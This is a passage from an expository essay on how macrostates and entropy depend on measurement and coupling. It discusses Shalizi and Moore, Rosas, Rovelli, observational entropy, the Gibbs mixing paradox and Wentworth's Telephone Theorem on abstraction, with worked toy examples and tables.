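Three microstates cannot be divided into infinitely many groups. The causal states are still well defined as sets of histories, but each now corresponds to a probability distribution over microstates. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes that in general the causal states may form a finite, fractal or continuous set. The problem does not arise in ordinary mechanics, where T is deterministic and invertible, because each microstate then has exactly one past, and so one history and one causal state. But Shalizi and Moore allow T to be random, and then their claim to have found a partition of phase space holds only in some cases, such as the ring with the coin.

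### Predictive efficiency and emergence

Some Markovian descriptions waste more information than others. Let C be the statistical complexity, and let E be the mutual information between past and future readings. Knowing the causal state reduces uncertainty about the future by E bits, but specifying it takes C bits. Shalizi and Moore call the ratio E/C predictive efficiency, a measure they take from the work of A. Jay Palmer. It is the fraction of the stored information that makes a difference to later readings, and it can never exceed 1. When the readings are their own causal states,

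E = C − h,

where h is the average uncertainty about the next reading, given the present one.

Shalizi and Moore's example is a cubic centimetre of argon with fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms. Its internal energy is the only macroscopic variable that fluctuates. They calculate that the energy has a Shannon entropy of 33.3 bits, and that 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise every millisecond. That leaves 28.9 bits of predictive information, so the efficiency is 28.9/33.3 = 0.87. The microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits to specify, and about half of that becomes uncertain within a nanosecond, so its efficiency is 0.5.

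The comparison uses different time steps, which favours the microstate. The energy's efficiency would be almost 1 with a one-nanosecond step, and the microstate's would be almost 0 with a one-millisecond step.

The 0.87 also depends on how finely the instrument records energy, so it is a property of the argon and the instrument together. If the instrument distinguished about a thousand times as many values, C and h would each rise by about 10 bits while E hardly changed, and the efficiency would fall to about 0.67. The contrast between energy and microstate would remain at any realistic precision.

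Shalizi and Moore define one set of variables as emergent from another when it is a coarse-graining of the other and can be predicted more efficiently. Thermodynamics emerges from molecular dynamics in this sense, and they say it generally emerges from hydrodynamics too. Crutchfield calls the opposite case, in which coarse-graining lowers the efficiency, "submergence".

In the toy gas with random hopping, the definition distinguishes the counter from the tag reader. Both are Markovian and lose information about the past equally fast, so neither property can distinguish them.

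| Variable | C (bits) | h (bits) | E (bits) | Efficiency E/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microstate | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Number on the left | 2.03 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Side that molecule a is on | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Whether the number on the left is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The number of molecules on the left emerges from the microstate and the position of a single molecule submerges, which agrees with what a physicist would want to record. But the variable in the last row, whether that number is even, gets a perfect score only because exactly one molecule crosses at every tick, and no thermodynamic theory uses such a variable. Efficiency can therefore help to rule out bad variables, but maximising it would not lead to the ones physicists use.

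### What Shalizi and Moore mean by subjective

Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are both subjective and objective. The starting variables are subjective because they depend on what an observer can measure and wants to predict. Whether the observer then ends up adding variables, dropping some or keeping the original ones is objective, because it depends only on the microscopic dynamics and not on anyone's hopes or decisions.

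Shalizi and Moore illustrate this with a story in which officials bring them a beaker of black goo and ask what will make it quiver. They can X-ray it, photograph it, attach voltmeters or scatter neutrons through it, all of which they describe as ways of "physically coupling to it". A voltmeter attached to the goo has the same causal states whatever its owner thinks the goo is. So most of what they call subjective is relative to a measurement channel, and very little is relative to belief. The exception, which they acknowledge, is the role of interests in choosing f.

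This view also explains how thermodynamics and hydrodynamics can both be right about the same fluid. Measurements of local density have one set of causal states and measurements of overall totals have another. Coarsening a Markovian description usually makes it non-Markovian, but when it stays Markovian, both levels are self-sufficient. Shalizi and Moore say that we use the two levels to answer different questions. They write that Nature has a definite answer to every question but that "Nature has no preferred questions", so neither level is more objective.

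That last remark is stronger than their results. They prove that T and f together determine the causal states, which leaves open whether physics makes some choices of f far more common or more useful than others. They admit they have no explanation for why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems with completely different microscopic physics. They also don't justify treating a mechanical system statistically, saying only that they suspect the answer lies in how thoroughly its dynamics mix.

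### Levels that are closed to microscopic detail

Shalizi and Moore's test asks whether past readings would improve a prediction. A more demanding test is whether knowledge of the microstates would. Rosas and colleagues call a level of description informationally closed if it would not. For microstates X and readings Z, the condition is

I[past of Z; future of Z] = I[past of X; future of Z].

One of their examples shows why the difference matters. A system has four microstates. From 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. An instrument shows A for microstates 1 and 2, and B for 3 and 4. If the system is equally likely to start in any microstate, the readings look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. They have a single causal state, and no history of readings helps to predict the next reading. Yet the current microstate determines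 the next reading, which is A after 1 or 3 and B after 2 or 4.

Shalizi and Moore's macrostates are still optimal here for someone who has only this instrument. But readings can evidently pass the Markovian test because the instrument misses the variable that drives them, rather than because they describe a self-contained level of the system. How random the readings are also depends on how the system starts. If it is known to start in microstate 1, the next reading is certain to be A.

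Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure. A level is causally closed if the distinctions that matter for its future are the same whether drawn from the microstates or from the readings. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. A level is computationally closed if its causal states are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the microscopic process. Every informationally closed level that depends only on the present microstate is also computationally closed. The converse fails, because the four-state system is computationally closed but not informationally closed. They caution that causal states, despite their name, are guaranteed to predict what would happen under an intervention only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise they are just the best available predictors.

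The toy gas with random hopping is a case of the Ehrenfest model. Rosas and colleagues show that in this model the number of molecules on the left is closed however the gas starts. Choosing which molecules go on each side, rather than just how many, gives no extra control over the later numbers. Rosas and colleagues also find closed levels in other models, such as the energy of a simple magnet with interchangeable spins.

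Closure also helps to explain why entropy increases. According to *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026), macroscopic variables are well chosen if their present values determine how they change, regardless of microscopic details. This guarantees an entropy that never falls, and without it the entropy can go up and down. In the invertible version of the toy gas, for example, the number on the left does not determine its next value, and the Boltzmann entropy can rise at one tick and fall back at the next.

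On the other hand, closure is too easy to achieve. Pure noise is closed because nothing predicts it, and any conserved quantity is closed too. Rosas and colleagues respond by comparing the causal states of different levels. Noise has only one, so it counts as computationally trivial. The review *Emergence* (2025) says it is unclear how these kinds of closure relate to novelty, another common definition of emergence.

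Other researchers select levels by different criteria. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) looks for levels that add causal structure absent at finer levels, and it counts causal relations as strong when each state has few possible effects and most effects have a single cause. The odd-even level of the ring is closed, but it could hardly add anything by this standard, since each position already has one successor and one predecessor. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, offer a framework that covers several such theories, including computational mechanics. They define emergence as an improvement in a chosen attribute under a chosen coarse-graining. They argue that picking the coarse-graining that maximises the attribute makes the result less dependent on the observer. However, the best coarse-graining may not be unique, and the attribute still has to be chosen.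 Their observers, like Shalizi and Moore's, differ in which distinctions they keep, not in what they believe.

### How symmetry limits the choice

In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) shows that many closed levels come from symmetries, which are transformations that rearrange a system's microstates without changing the transition probabilities. Grouping the microstates that a set of symmetries turns into one another always gives a closed level, and smaller sets give finer levels. Rosas points out that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary, so a system can have other closed levels.

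On the ring, rotations have this property, because the system moves one step clockwise wherever it is. Rotations by two positions give the odd-even partition. A rotation by three gives the opposite pairs {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Allowing every rotation puts all six positions in one group, and allowing none leaves each position on its own. These are the only four partitions of the ring in which the present group determines the next one. They can't all be ranked from coarse to fine, because neither the odd-even partition nor the partition into opposite pairs is a refinement of the other.

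The ring's six positions can be divided into groups in 203 ways, so there are 203 instruments that read the position without error and differ in what they distinguish. One always gives the same reading and has one causal state. Another has two causal states, four have three, and the remaining 197 have six. The dynamics reduce the 203 measurements to these four sets of macrostates, and the instrument determines which set applies.

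The 197 also illustrate a problem with exact readings. In a deterministic system, such readings usually reveal the microstate eventually, and the Boltzmann entropy is then zero. In the ring, this happens within five ticks. A real gas has far too many microstates for a few instruments to do this in any reasonable time, and real readings are noisy. But without noise or randomness in the dynamics, Shalizi and Moore's macrostates could shrink to single microstates. Shalizi found the same difficulty in the idea of an ideal observer who never forgets a reading.

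In the Ehrenfest model, any two molecules can swap places without affecting the probabilities, and grouping microstates that differ only by such swaps gives the number of molecules on each side. If only b, c and d can be swapped, the result is the partition of the counter and the tag reader combined. Rosas describes the number of molecules as the coarsest closed level of the model. That is true only among levels that come from swapping molecules. Whether the number on one side is even or odd is also a closed level, and it is coarser.

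Rosas then applies the same symmetries to the beliefs of an observer who receives a noisy reading of every molecule's side and updates a probability for every microstate. With 40 molecules, a single update would take about two weeks on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. With 50, it would take around 40,000 years. If the observer adds up the readings and tracks only the number of molecules on one side, each update takes a tiny fraction of a second. These simpler beliefs are less informative about that number than the full set, but the observer can update them without using the full set.

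This shortcut requires the measurement to have the same symmetry as the dynamics. In Rosas's example it does, because every molecule's reading is equally likely to be wrong. If the instrument read molecule a more reliably than the others, swapping a with b would change the probabilities of the readings, and the proof would no longer apply, even though the gas's dynamics would be unchanged.

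## Rovelli: the coupling between two systems fixes the macrostates

Shalizi and Moore let an observer's interests influence the choice of measurement, but Rovelli, a physicist who works mainly on quantum gravity, leaves the observer out of that choice. In his account, a gas has macrostates only relative to a second physical system, and the interaction between the two determines those macrostates. Entropy then depends on the state of the gas and on the interaction Hamiltonian, which describes how the two systems interact, rather than on the microstate alone or on anyone's knowledge.

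### What the interaction Hamiltonian determines

A Hamiltonian is a function that gives the total energy for every microstate, and in mechanics it determines how everything moves. For two systems with microstates s and b, it has three parts:

H(s, b) = H₁(s) + H₂(b) + H_int(s, b).

The first two parts are the energies that the systems would have on their own. The third part, the interaction Hamiltonian, depends on both systems, and every force that one exerts on the other comes from it. Suppose s enters H_int only through a few quantities, A₁, A₂ and so on. Any two microstates with the same values of those quantities then exert the same forces on the second system.

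Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, describes a box of large balls and a small ball that is attracted to some of them, with the total pull directed towards their average position. Springs would produce such a pull. If a spring of stiffness k joins the small ball, at position y, to each of n large balls at positions x₁ to xₙ, the energy in the springs is

(k/2) Σ(xᵢ − y)² = (k/2) Σxᵢ² − knyA + (k/2)ny²,

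where A is the average of the xᵢ. The first term on the right concerns only the large balls and the last only the small one. The middle term involves both, and the large balls enter it only through A. Four balls at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 therefore pull exactly as hard as four balls at position 4.

The forces are the same only at that moment. If the balls have different velocities in the two cases, A may soon differ too. The coupling therefore plays the same role as Shalizi and Moore's observation function f. It determines which microstates act alike now, but whether A's present value can be used to predict its future values depends on the dynamics.

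A real piston is a harder case than a small ball. Each gas molecule that hits it pushes on particular atoms in its surface, so the full interaction Hamiltonian contains the position of every nearby molecule. Pressure emerges only if we describe the piston by its overall position, which responds to the average of a vast number of impacts. So the coupling gives the gas a macroscopic variable only once we have chosen one for the piston. Using a third system to make that choice raises the same problem, since the third system is also made of atoms.

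This limits Rovelli's claim but doesn't defeat it. Once we specify a variable of the second system, physics determines which gas microstates affect it alike, whatever anyone believes. So macrostates are more accurately described as relative to a variable of another system than to the system as a whole.

### Entropy relative to a list of variables

Rovelli writes the entropy of a microstate s as

S_A(s) = log ∫ ds′ ∏ₙ δ(Aₙ(s′) − Aₙ(s)).

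Here s′ runs over every possible microstate. The δ factors discard each s′ that differs from s in any of the coupled variables Aₙ, and the integral gives the volume of what remains. In the toy gas the integral becomes a simple count, and a coupling to the number of molecules on the left gives the same entropies as the counter. (For a continuous phase space the answer depends on the unit of volume, and Planck's constant supplies a natural one.)

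The formula's inputs are a microstate and a list of variables. Neither is a state of knowledge, so the objection about the melting ice cube doesn't apply.

Rovelli illustrates the dependence on variables with a box of balls that are white or black and also charged or neutral. In one arrangement, all the white balls are on the left and the charges are spread randomly. In another, all the charged balls are on the left and the colours are spread randomly. An eye responds to colour and an electrometer to charge.

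Suppose there are 20 balls, five of each kind, with ten on each side. A microstate specifies which ten are on the left. The eye responds to the number of white balls on the left, and the electrometer to the number of charged ones.

| Arrangement | Entropy relative to the eye | Entropy relative to the electrometer |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by colour, five charged balls on each side | 0 bits | 15.95 bits |
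| Sorted by charge, five white balls on each side | 15.95 bits | 0 bits |

There is one way to put all ten white balls on the left, and 252 × 252 = 63,504 ways to put five white and five black balls there. Rovelli says both observers are right about the entropy. A photodiode could replace the eye without changing any number in the table.

### Mixing oxygen and nitrogen

In an example that matters in engineering, Rovelli compares air that interacts with its surroundings through one piston with air that interacts through two, one with a filter permeable to oxygen and the other with a filter permeable to nitrogen. The two cases require different entropy functions for the same air.

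Suppose the left half of a box contains half a mole of oxygen and the right half contains half a mole of nitrogen, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. Each molecule now has twice as much space, so for N molecules the number of microstates grows by a factor of 2ᴺ. One mole has a total Nk equal to the gas constant R, 8.314 J/K, so the entropy rises by

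ΔS = k ln 2ᴺ = R ln 2 = 5.76 J/K.

Goshen College's *Entropy of mixing* derives the general formula, ΔS = −nR Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, by sliding selective membranes through the gases. Here n is the total number of moles and xᵢ is the mole fraction of each gas.

The membranes let us extract work from the gases as they mix. One stops oxygen and lets nitrogen through, so the oxygen pushes it across the box while expanding to twice its volume. At 25 °C this can deliver up to 859 joules. The nitrogen does the same with the other membrane, so the total is at most 1,718 joules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight about 17.5 metres. This total equals the absolute temperature multiplied by ΔS, which is 5.76 J/K. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat.

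A single ordinary piston extracts none of this work. The total volume, pressure and temperature are the same before and after mixing, so both arrangements belong to the same macrostate and the entropy change is zero. Putting the partition back restores every quantity the piston responds to.

A device can also respond to the difference between the gases without being able to extract the work. Oxygen is heavier than nitrogen, so if the box sits on a pivot, it tips to the left, with 16 grams on that side and 14 on the other. After mixing, it balances. Relative to the mass and number of molecules on each side, mixing raises the entropy by the full 5.76 J/K, because half a mole weighing 16 grams can only be pure oxygen. But tipping the box recovers almost none of the 1,718 joules. Rovelli requires "the possibility of their independent variation" as well as a coupling to each gas. The selective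 pistons meet this condition and the pivot doesn't, so entropy predicts available work only when the coupling lets the second system act on the variables as well as respond to them.

The entropy of mixing is R ln 2 for any two different ideal gases, however similar, but zero if they are identical. Saunders (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, calls this the discontinuity puzzle. It is puzzling if entropy belongs to the gas alone, since a tiny change in the molecules should hardly matter. If entropy is relative to a coupling, the jump reflects whether we have a device that can separate the gases.

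### Jaynes's undiscovered element

Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that one dissolves in Whifnium, an element that nobody has yet discovered. Physicists today assign zero entropy to the mixing of two samples of argon, and all their measurements are consistent with this. In the next century, someone makes a Whifnium piston that lets only one kind of argon through. With the quantities above, it yields 859 joules, half of the available work. A piston made of Whafnium, a second new element, lets only the other kind through and yields the rest.

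Jaynes points out that the discovery of isotopes came very close to this story. According to Saunders, Maxwell had already considered in the nineteenth century that chemists might learn to separate two gases they had thought were the same. Maxwell concluded that the dissipation of energy depends on our knowledge. Saunders doubts that this follows, although he accepts that the entropy of mixing depends on processes other than the one that actually takes place.

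By Rovelli's formula, the discovery of Whifnium did not change the entropy of mixing. Relative to total volume, the entropy was zero before the discovery and still is, and relative to a pair of selective pistons it was always R ln 2. Jaynes adds that experimenters who have the new pistons can leave them unused, keep the old variables and still predict their measurements correctly. The entropy seems to change only if we don't say what it is relative to.

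This answer counts a piston that nobody has built as a second system, and Rovelli's wording doesn't settle whether that is allowed. The 2015 paper says that "concrete existing interactions" determine the coarse-graining, but it also describes the macroscopic variables as those that "can be manipulated and measured". Rovelli's *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) refers to "available physical interactions". These phrases suggest three different views.

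If only existing couplings count, argon gains a new entropy when the first Whifnium piston enters the cylinder. That is not absurd, because a man can become an uncle without any change in himself. But a sealed bottle of air with no piston would have no entropy relative to a piston, even though engineers routinely calculate what such air would do if they attached one.

If couplings that people could build also count, the engineers' calculation makes sense. But the entropy then depends on which couplings people have the materials and skills to build at the time.

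The broadest view counts every coupling that the laws of physics permit. *The Gibbs Paradox Revisited* (2010) argues that a classical molecule's position and momentum carry information about where it came from. A membrane could in principle use this information to sort molecules of the same gas, so even mixing nitrogen with nitrogen would raise the entropy. *The Logic of Identity* (2014) agrees, and says the effect disappears only because thermodynamics considers a limited set of quantities. But if every possible coupling counts at once, then a coupling to the complete microstate also counts, and every entropy is zero.

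The best response is always to name the coupling and to treat claims about unbuilt devices as conditionals. "A pair of selective pistons would get 1,718 joules from this argon" is already true in Jaynes's story, even though nobody knows it. The couplings that exist determine how much work the argon does. This reading makes sense of all three of Rovelli's phrases, but it means that a gas has no single value for its entropy.

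### Observational entropy

Physicists now have a general quantity that includes the measurement in its definition. Observational entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/Vᵢ) = H(p) + Σ pᵢ log Vᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Vᵢ is the volume, or number, of states that give it. The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of the outcomes, and the second is the average Boltzmann entropy that remains once the outcome is known.

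If the toy gas with random hopping starts from LLRR, the counter is initially certain to read 2, so the observational entropy equals the Boltzmann entropy, 2.58 bits. After one tick the count is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and each count has four microstates. The Boltzmann term falls to 2 bits, but uncertainty about the reading adds 1 bit, so the observational entropy rises to 3 bits.

The definition also works for noisy instruments, where Vᵢ is the sum, over all microstates, of the chance that each would produce outcome i. If the tag reader is wrong 10% of the time, both of its outcomes still have a volume of 8, but the observational entropy of LLRR is 3.47 bits instead of 3. *Probing Chaos and Criticality with Observational Entropy and Finite-Resolution Measurements* (2026) notes that making a measurement coarser never lowers the observational entropy.

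The idea goes back to John von Neumann, but the quantity named after him is a different one. The von Neumann entropy of a quantum state ρ is −Tr(ρ log ρ), a quantum version of Shannon entropy. It is zero for a pure state, the most complete description that quantum mechanics allows, and it never changes in an isolated system. Observational entropy, by contrast, generally increases if the system starts in a macroscopic state, as *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (2025) explains. According to *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026), this can happen even when the microscopic dynamics are reversible, because the measurement is too coarse to follow them.

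Rossetti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Observational entropy of quantum correlations and entanglement*, show how to specify which couplings count. They collect the available measurements into a set χ and define the entropy relative to χ as the lowest observational entropy that any of them can give. If χ contains every possible measurement, this equals the von Neumann entropy, which is zero for a pure state. This is the quantum counterpart of the collapse that occurs when every possible coupling counts.

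A smaller set of measurements gives a larger entropy. For two maximally entangled particles in separate laboratories, each with two possible states, a joint measurement can bring the entropy down to zero. If each laboratory can measure only its own particle, the lowest value is 1 bit, even when the laboratories can communicate by telephone. Rossetti and colleagues prove that communication does help for some other states. Their definition doesn't specify whether χ should contain existing, buildable or possible measurements, so anyone who uses it must choose.

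### Knowledge without a channel

Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek (2025), in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems*, separate what an observer knows about a gas from what the observer can measure. Their model gas has equal numbers of blue and red particles, which start on opposite sides of a box. One observer can count each colour on each side. Three others can count only the total on each side, but they know different things about the colours. For one mole of particles, and ignoring terms that are negligible in a large gas, their formulas give these entropies in J/K, where S₀ is the first observer's initial value:

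| What the observer can count on each side | What the observer knows | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour | The number of each colour | S₀ | S₀ + 5.76 |
| Total only | The number of each colour | S₀ + 5.76 | S₀ + 5.76 |
| Total only | That two colours exist | S₀ + 5.76 | S₀ + 5.76 |
| Total only | Nothing about colours | S₀ | S₀ |

Learning that there are two colours adds 5.76 J/K to an observer's entropy both before and after mixing, so the entropy change on mixing stays the same unless the observer has an instrument that responds to colour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that an observer who has never heard of the colours can extract as much work as one who knows about them but cannot measure them. An observer who can measure them can extract more. For an ideal gas the advantage is only about 80% of NkT ln 2, because an isolated gas takes in no heat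 and so cools as it does work. Here T is a temperature they calculate from an observer's entropy, not a thermometer reading.

This favours the channel-relative view over the belief-relative one, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that a particle's energy does not depend on its colour, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit is false of many systems. The assumptions ensure that colour makes no difference to anything the colour-blind observers do, so the result is less surprising than it first appears. It still shows that beliefs can affect the absolute value of an entropy without affecting the changes that matter for work.

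It is harder to say what a device responds to when the gases are quantum. *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (Yadin, Morris and Adesso, 2020) considers two gases that differ only in spin, and an observer whose equipment acts only on the particles' positions. In classical physics, this observer gets no work from the difference between the gases. In quantum physics, the observer generally does, and for a large, dilute gas gets nearly as much as someone who can measure spin.

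The reason is that quantum mechanics links position to spin. Bosons are particles whose joint state must stay the same when two of them swap places. If one boson has spin up and the other spin down, the spin part of their state can be symmetric or antisymmetric under the swap, with probability 1/2 each, and the position part has to match it. If both have spin up, the position part is always symmetric. Equipment that never interacts with spin can therefore respond differently in the two cases.

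The physics of the coupling thus matters more than whether the observer can tell the gases apart directly. But exploiting the effect in a large gas would require control over the collective symmetry of all its particles, which is physically possible but beyond any ordinary laboratory.

### Laws that hold at every resolution

Thermodynamics can have general laws even if each instrument gives its own entropy. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (Rubino, Brukner and Manzano, 2025) shows this for one broad class of experiments, in which an experimenter measures a system's energy with limited precision, drives the system with an external force, and measures again. At every level of precision, the average work is at least the change in free energy, which is the usual form of the second law for such a process.

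The quantities in the law do depend on the instrument's precision. In a model of an oscillator with 12 energy levels, Rubino and colleagues found that more work was wasted with a coarse instrument than with a precise one when the driving force was weak, and less when it was strong. This is partly because their experimenter uses the same coarse instrument to prepare the system again after the first measurement. Precision therefore affects what physically happens to the oscillator as well as what the experimenter learns.

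Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, bring many earlier definitions of entropy into one formula:

S = S(τ) − D_M(ρ‖τ).

M is the measurement and τ is a prior, an initial estimate of the state based on constraints such as a known average energy. The last term is the information that the measurement adds to that estimate. The formula gives Jaynes's maximum entropy when there is no measurement, and a Boltzmann entropy when the measurement's outcome is certain. The macrostates come entirely from M, so they can be relative to the measurement channel even if someone interprets τ as a belief.

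A formula that applies to any measurement does not determine which measurements belong to thermodynamics. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) reserves the term "thermodynamic entropy" for coarse-grainings associated with thermodynamic observables, such as the energy in each local region. Rovelli's account offers a reason for such a restriction. We can define a measurement of whether the number of molecules on the left is even, but no ordinary piston or thermometer responds to that property.

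## Wentworth: abstractions as the information that reaches distant systems

Rovelli's piston touches the gas, but most things that a gas affects are further away, and its influence reaches them only through a long series of other interactions. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, bases an account of abstraction on this fact. In his view, a good abstraction of a thing is the information about it that still matters far away, after the physics in between has removed the rest. Shalizi and Moore let an observer choose what to measure, whereas in Wentworth's account the intervening air, metal or wiring mostly determines which information gets through.

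### From useful questions to distant things

Wentworth's introduction to the idea, *Public Static* (2020), begins with a broader definition. An abstract model discards information from a detailed model but still answers some questions correctly. A street map of New York, for example, leaves out potholes and power lines but still gives the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park. But this definition excludes nothing. Even the average height of every thousandth molecule in a gas is a perfect abstraction for anyone whose only question is about that average.

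Wentworth therefore limits the questions to those about distant things. Let X be the variables to summarise, and let Y be any variables that X can affect only through many noisy variables in between. A summary f(X) is good if, for every such Y,

Pr(Y | X) = Pr(Y | f(X)).

The summary then predicts distant things as well as the full details would. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit make no difference more than a few microns away, because noise in the chip swamps them, but the numbers still affect what the screen shows.

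*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) gives the example of an astronomer who predicts the Sun's path and treats other stars as points with a mass and a position. This works extremely well because, even at the distance of the nearest stars, the shape of a Sun-sized star changes its pull on us by less than one part in 10¹⁵. But the star's light also reaches us and carries information about its temperature and chemical composition. Wentworth's condition covers every distant variable, so mass and position alone don't strictly satisfy it. The astronomer ignores the star's spectrum because it is irrelevant to the Sun's path.

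Under the 2020 definition, the modeller also chooses which variables count as nearby. They might be close together in space, or neighbours in a graph of causes and effects. Wentworth's later work replaces this with a sequence of layers.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players stand in a line and each whispers to the next what they heard from the player before. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats physics as a game of Telephone. Suppose a thermometer is some distance from a toaster. The toaster can affect it only through the air between them, which we can divide into layers, each surrounding the one before.

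Each layer is a Markov blanket, meaning that given the values of its variables, everything inside it is statistically independent of everything outside. The layers are numbered outward from M₀, and because physical interactions are local, M₀ can affect Mₙ₊₁ only through Mₙ. A layer may change the signal predictably without losing information. For example, the air is cooler further from the toaster, but someone who knows how much cooler can correct for it. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small draughts, destroy information.

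The proof follows the mutual information between M₀ and each later layer.

1. No layer can have more information about M₀ than the layer before it, so I[M₀; Mₙ₊₁] ≤ I[M₀; Mₙ]. This is the data processing inequality, and it holds because everything that Mₙ₊₁ reveals about M₀ came through Mₙ.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. If it starts out finite, it must therefore approach a limit.
3. Near that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing. The loss from one layer to the next equals I[M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁], so someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁ would learn almost nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ.
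4. If the loss is exactly zero, both layers give the same probabilities for M₀. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the whole distribution Pr(M₀ | Mₙ). Then, with probability 1,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. All the information that Mₙ has about M₀ is in fₙ(Mₙ), so information can travel an unlimited distance only in quantities that neighbouring layers share. In the game, the length of the message would survive if every player kept that length exactly the same, even if they garbled the words. Any one-to-one relabelling of fₙ works equally well, so a single number such as a temperature can replace a distribution if each determines the other.

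Wentworth's proof covers the case where the loss is exactly zero. Chan, Lang and Jenner later proved the general version in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). In that version, fₙ(Mₙ) converges as n grows but may never stop changing.

### What a long relay preserves

The simplest message is one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each relay flips the bit with probability e, the final value is correct with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2 after n relays. The table gives the mutual information between the original bit and the final one.

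| Steps | 10% error per step (bits) | 0.01% error per step (bits) | No errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.994 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.979 | 1 |
| 100 | less than 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.920 | 1 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.013 | 1 |

With a 10% chance of error at each step, the value after 20 steps is correct only 50.6% of the time. The constraint still holds in the limit, but only trivially. Whether the last relay shows 0 or 1, the probabilities for the original bit approach 50:50, so neighbouring layers give the same probabilities because neither carries any information about it.

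A relay can also preserve only part of the information. Suppose the error rate is 10% at the first step and halves at each step after that. However long the relay is, its output then carries at least about 0.33 bits of information about the original bit. Most of the loss happens in the early steps, where errors are most frequent.

A player who mishears the message can recover it by asking again, but only if the speaker still remembers it. That memory connects what happened earlier with what happens later, so a proper Markov blanket has to include it. The layer therefore still contains the information, and the repeated message does not skip it.

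### A box of gas

The layers can also follow one another in time. For a box of gas, Wentworth takes each blanket to be a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. Collisions rapidly amplify tiny quantum uncertainties, which ruins long-term predictions about individual molecules. Only the conserved quantities remain useful. These are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, or equivalently temperature, density and pressure. Wentworth says that if physicists found another constraint on the molecules' motion, they might want to add it to the list.

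This result is attractive because it gives the standard variables of thermodynamics without anyone having to choose them according to their interests. In the toy gas with random hopping, the variable that survives is less familiar. If all 16 microstates are equally likely at the start, the present microstate has 4 bits of information about the initial one at first, then 2 bits after one tick, 1.25 after two and 1.05 after three. The amount approaches 1 bit, which is whether the initial number of molecules on the left was even. All other information about the counter's initial reading is lost. The total number of molecules is always four, so it carries no information. Looking for the information that survives longest therefore leads to the same unhelpful variable as looking for predictive efficiency did.

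For the real gas, the argument also needs a source of noise. The dynamics of an isolated classical gas are invertible, so no information disappears and fₙ is equivalent to the complete microstate. Quantum uncertainty supplies the noise in this example. Elsewhere Wentworth relies on the limited precision of measurements, which raises the question of whose measurements they are.

### Copies of a piece of string

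The constraints only have to become exact in the limit, which Wentworth calls "the big loophole". For example, someone could cut two pieces of string to match an original, throw the original away, and repeat this with each new piece, so that layer n has 2ⁿ strings. Every cut is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches its parent.

The original length survives anyway, in the average length of each layer. The cuts that produce layer k add 2ᵏ independent errors, so they contribute only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average. After n layers the total is

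σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never reaches σ². If σ is 1 millimetre, the average of the million or so strings at layer 20 is typically off by 1 millimetre, about the same as a single first-generation copy. Any one of those strings is typically off by 4.5 millimetres, and that error grows without limit in later layers.

The averages of neighbouring layers get closer and closer but are almost never equal. At layer 20 they typically differ by about a thousandth of a millimetre. So Wentworth's claim that only deterministic constraints can carry information over long distances does not require any quantity ever to match exactly.

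But the number of copies has to keep growing. If every layer had 1,000 strings, each with one copy in the next layer, every generation would add σ²/1,000 to the variance of the average, and eventually the original length would be unrecoverable. Most physical objects have a fixed number of parts, so averaging alone can only delay the loss.

Wentworth suspects that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves an average over independent noise. The relay whose error rate halves at each step is a counterexample, but a contrived one, since it is hard to think of a physical process in which each step is more reliable than the last.

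### Two antennas on one house

The theorem applies to any sequence of nested blankets, and different sequences can give different abstractions of the same thing. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replies that one can draw the blankets along either direction, and that the surviving information will depend on that choice.

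Suppose the antennas point east and west. Vertical planes further and further east of the house carry the cartoon, planes further and further west carry the heart rates, and larger and larger spheres around the house carry both. The theorem also has no unit of distance. Filan points out that the spheres could be closely or loosely packed, so you can't tell by counting them whether something is three units away or ten. Wentworth agrees, and says the theorem only describes what happens in the limit.

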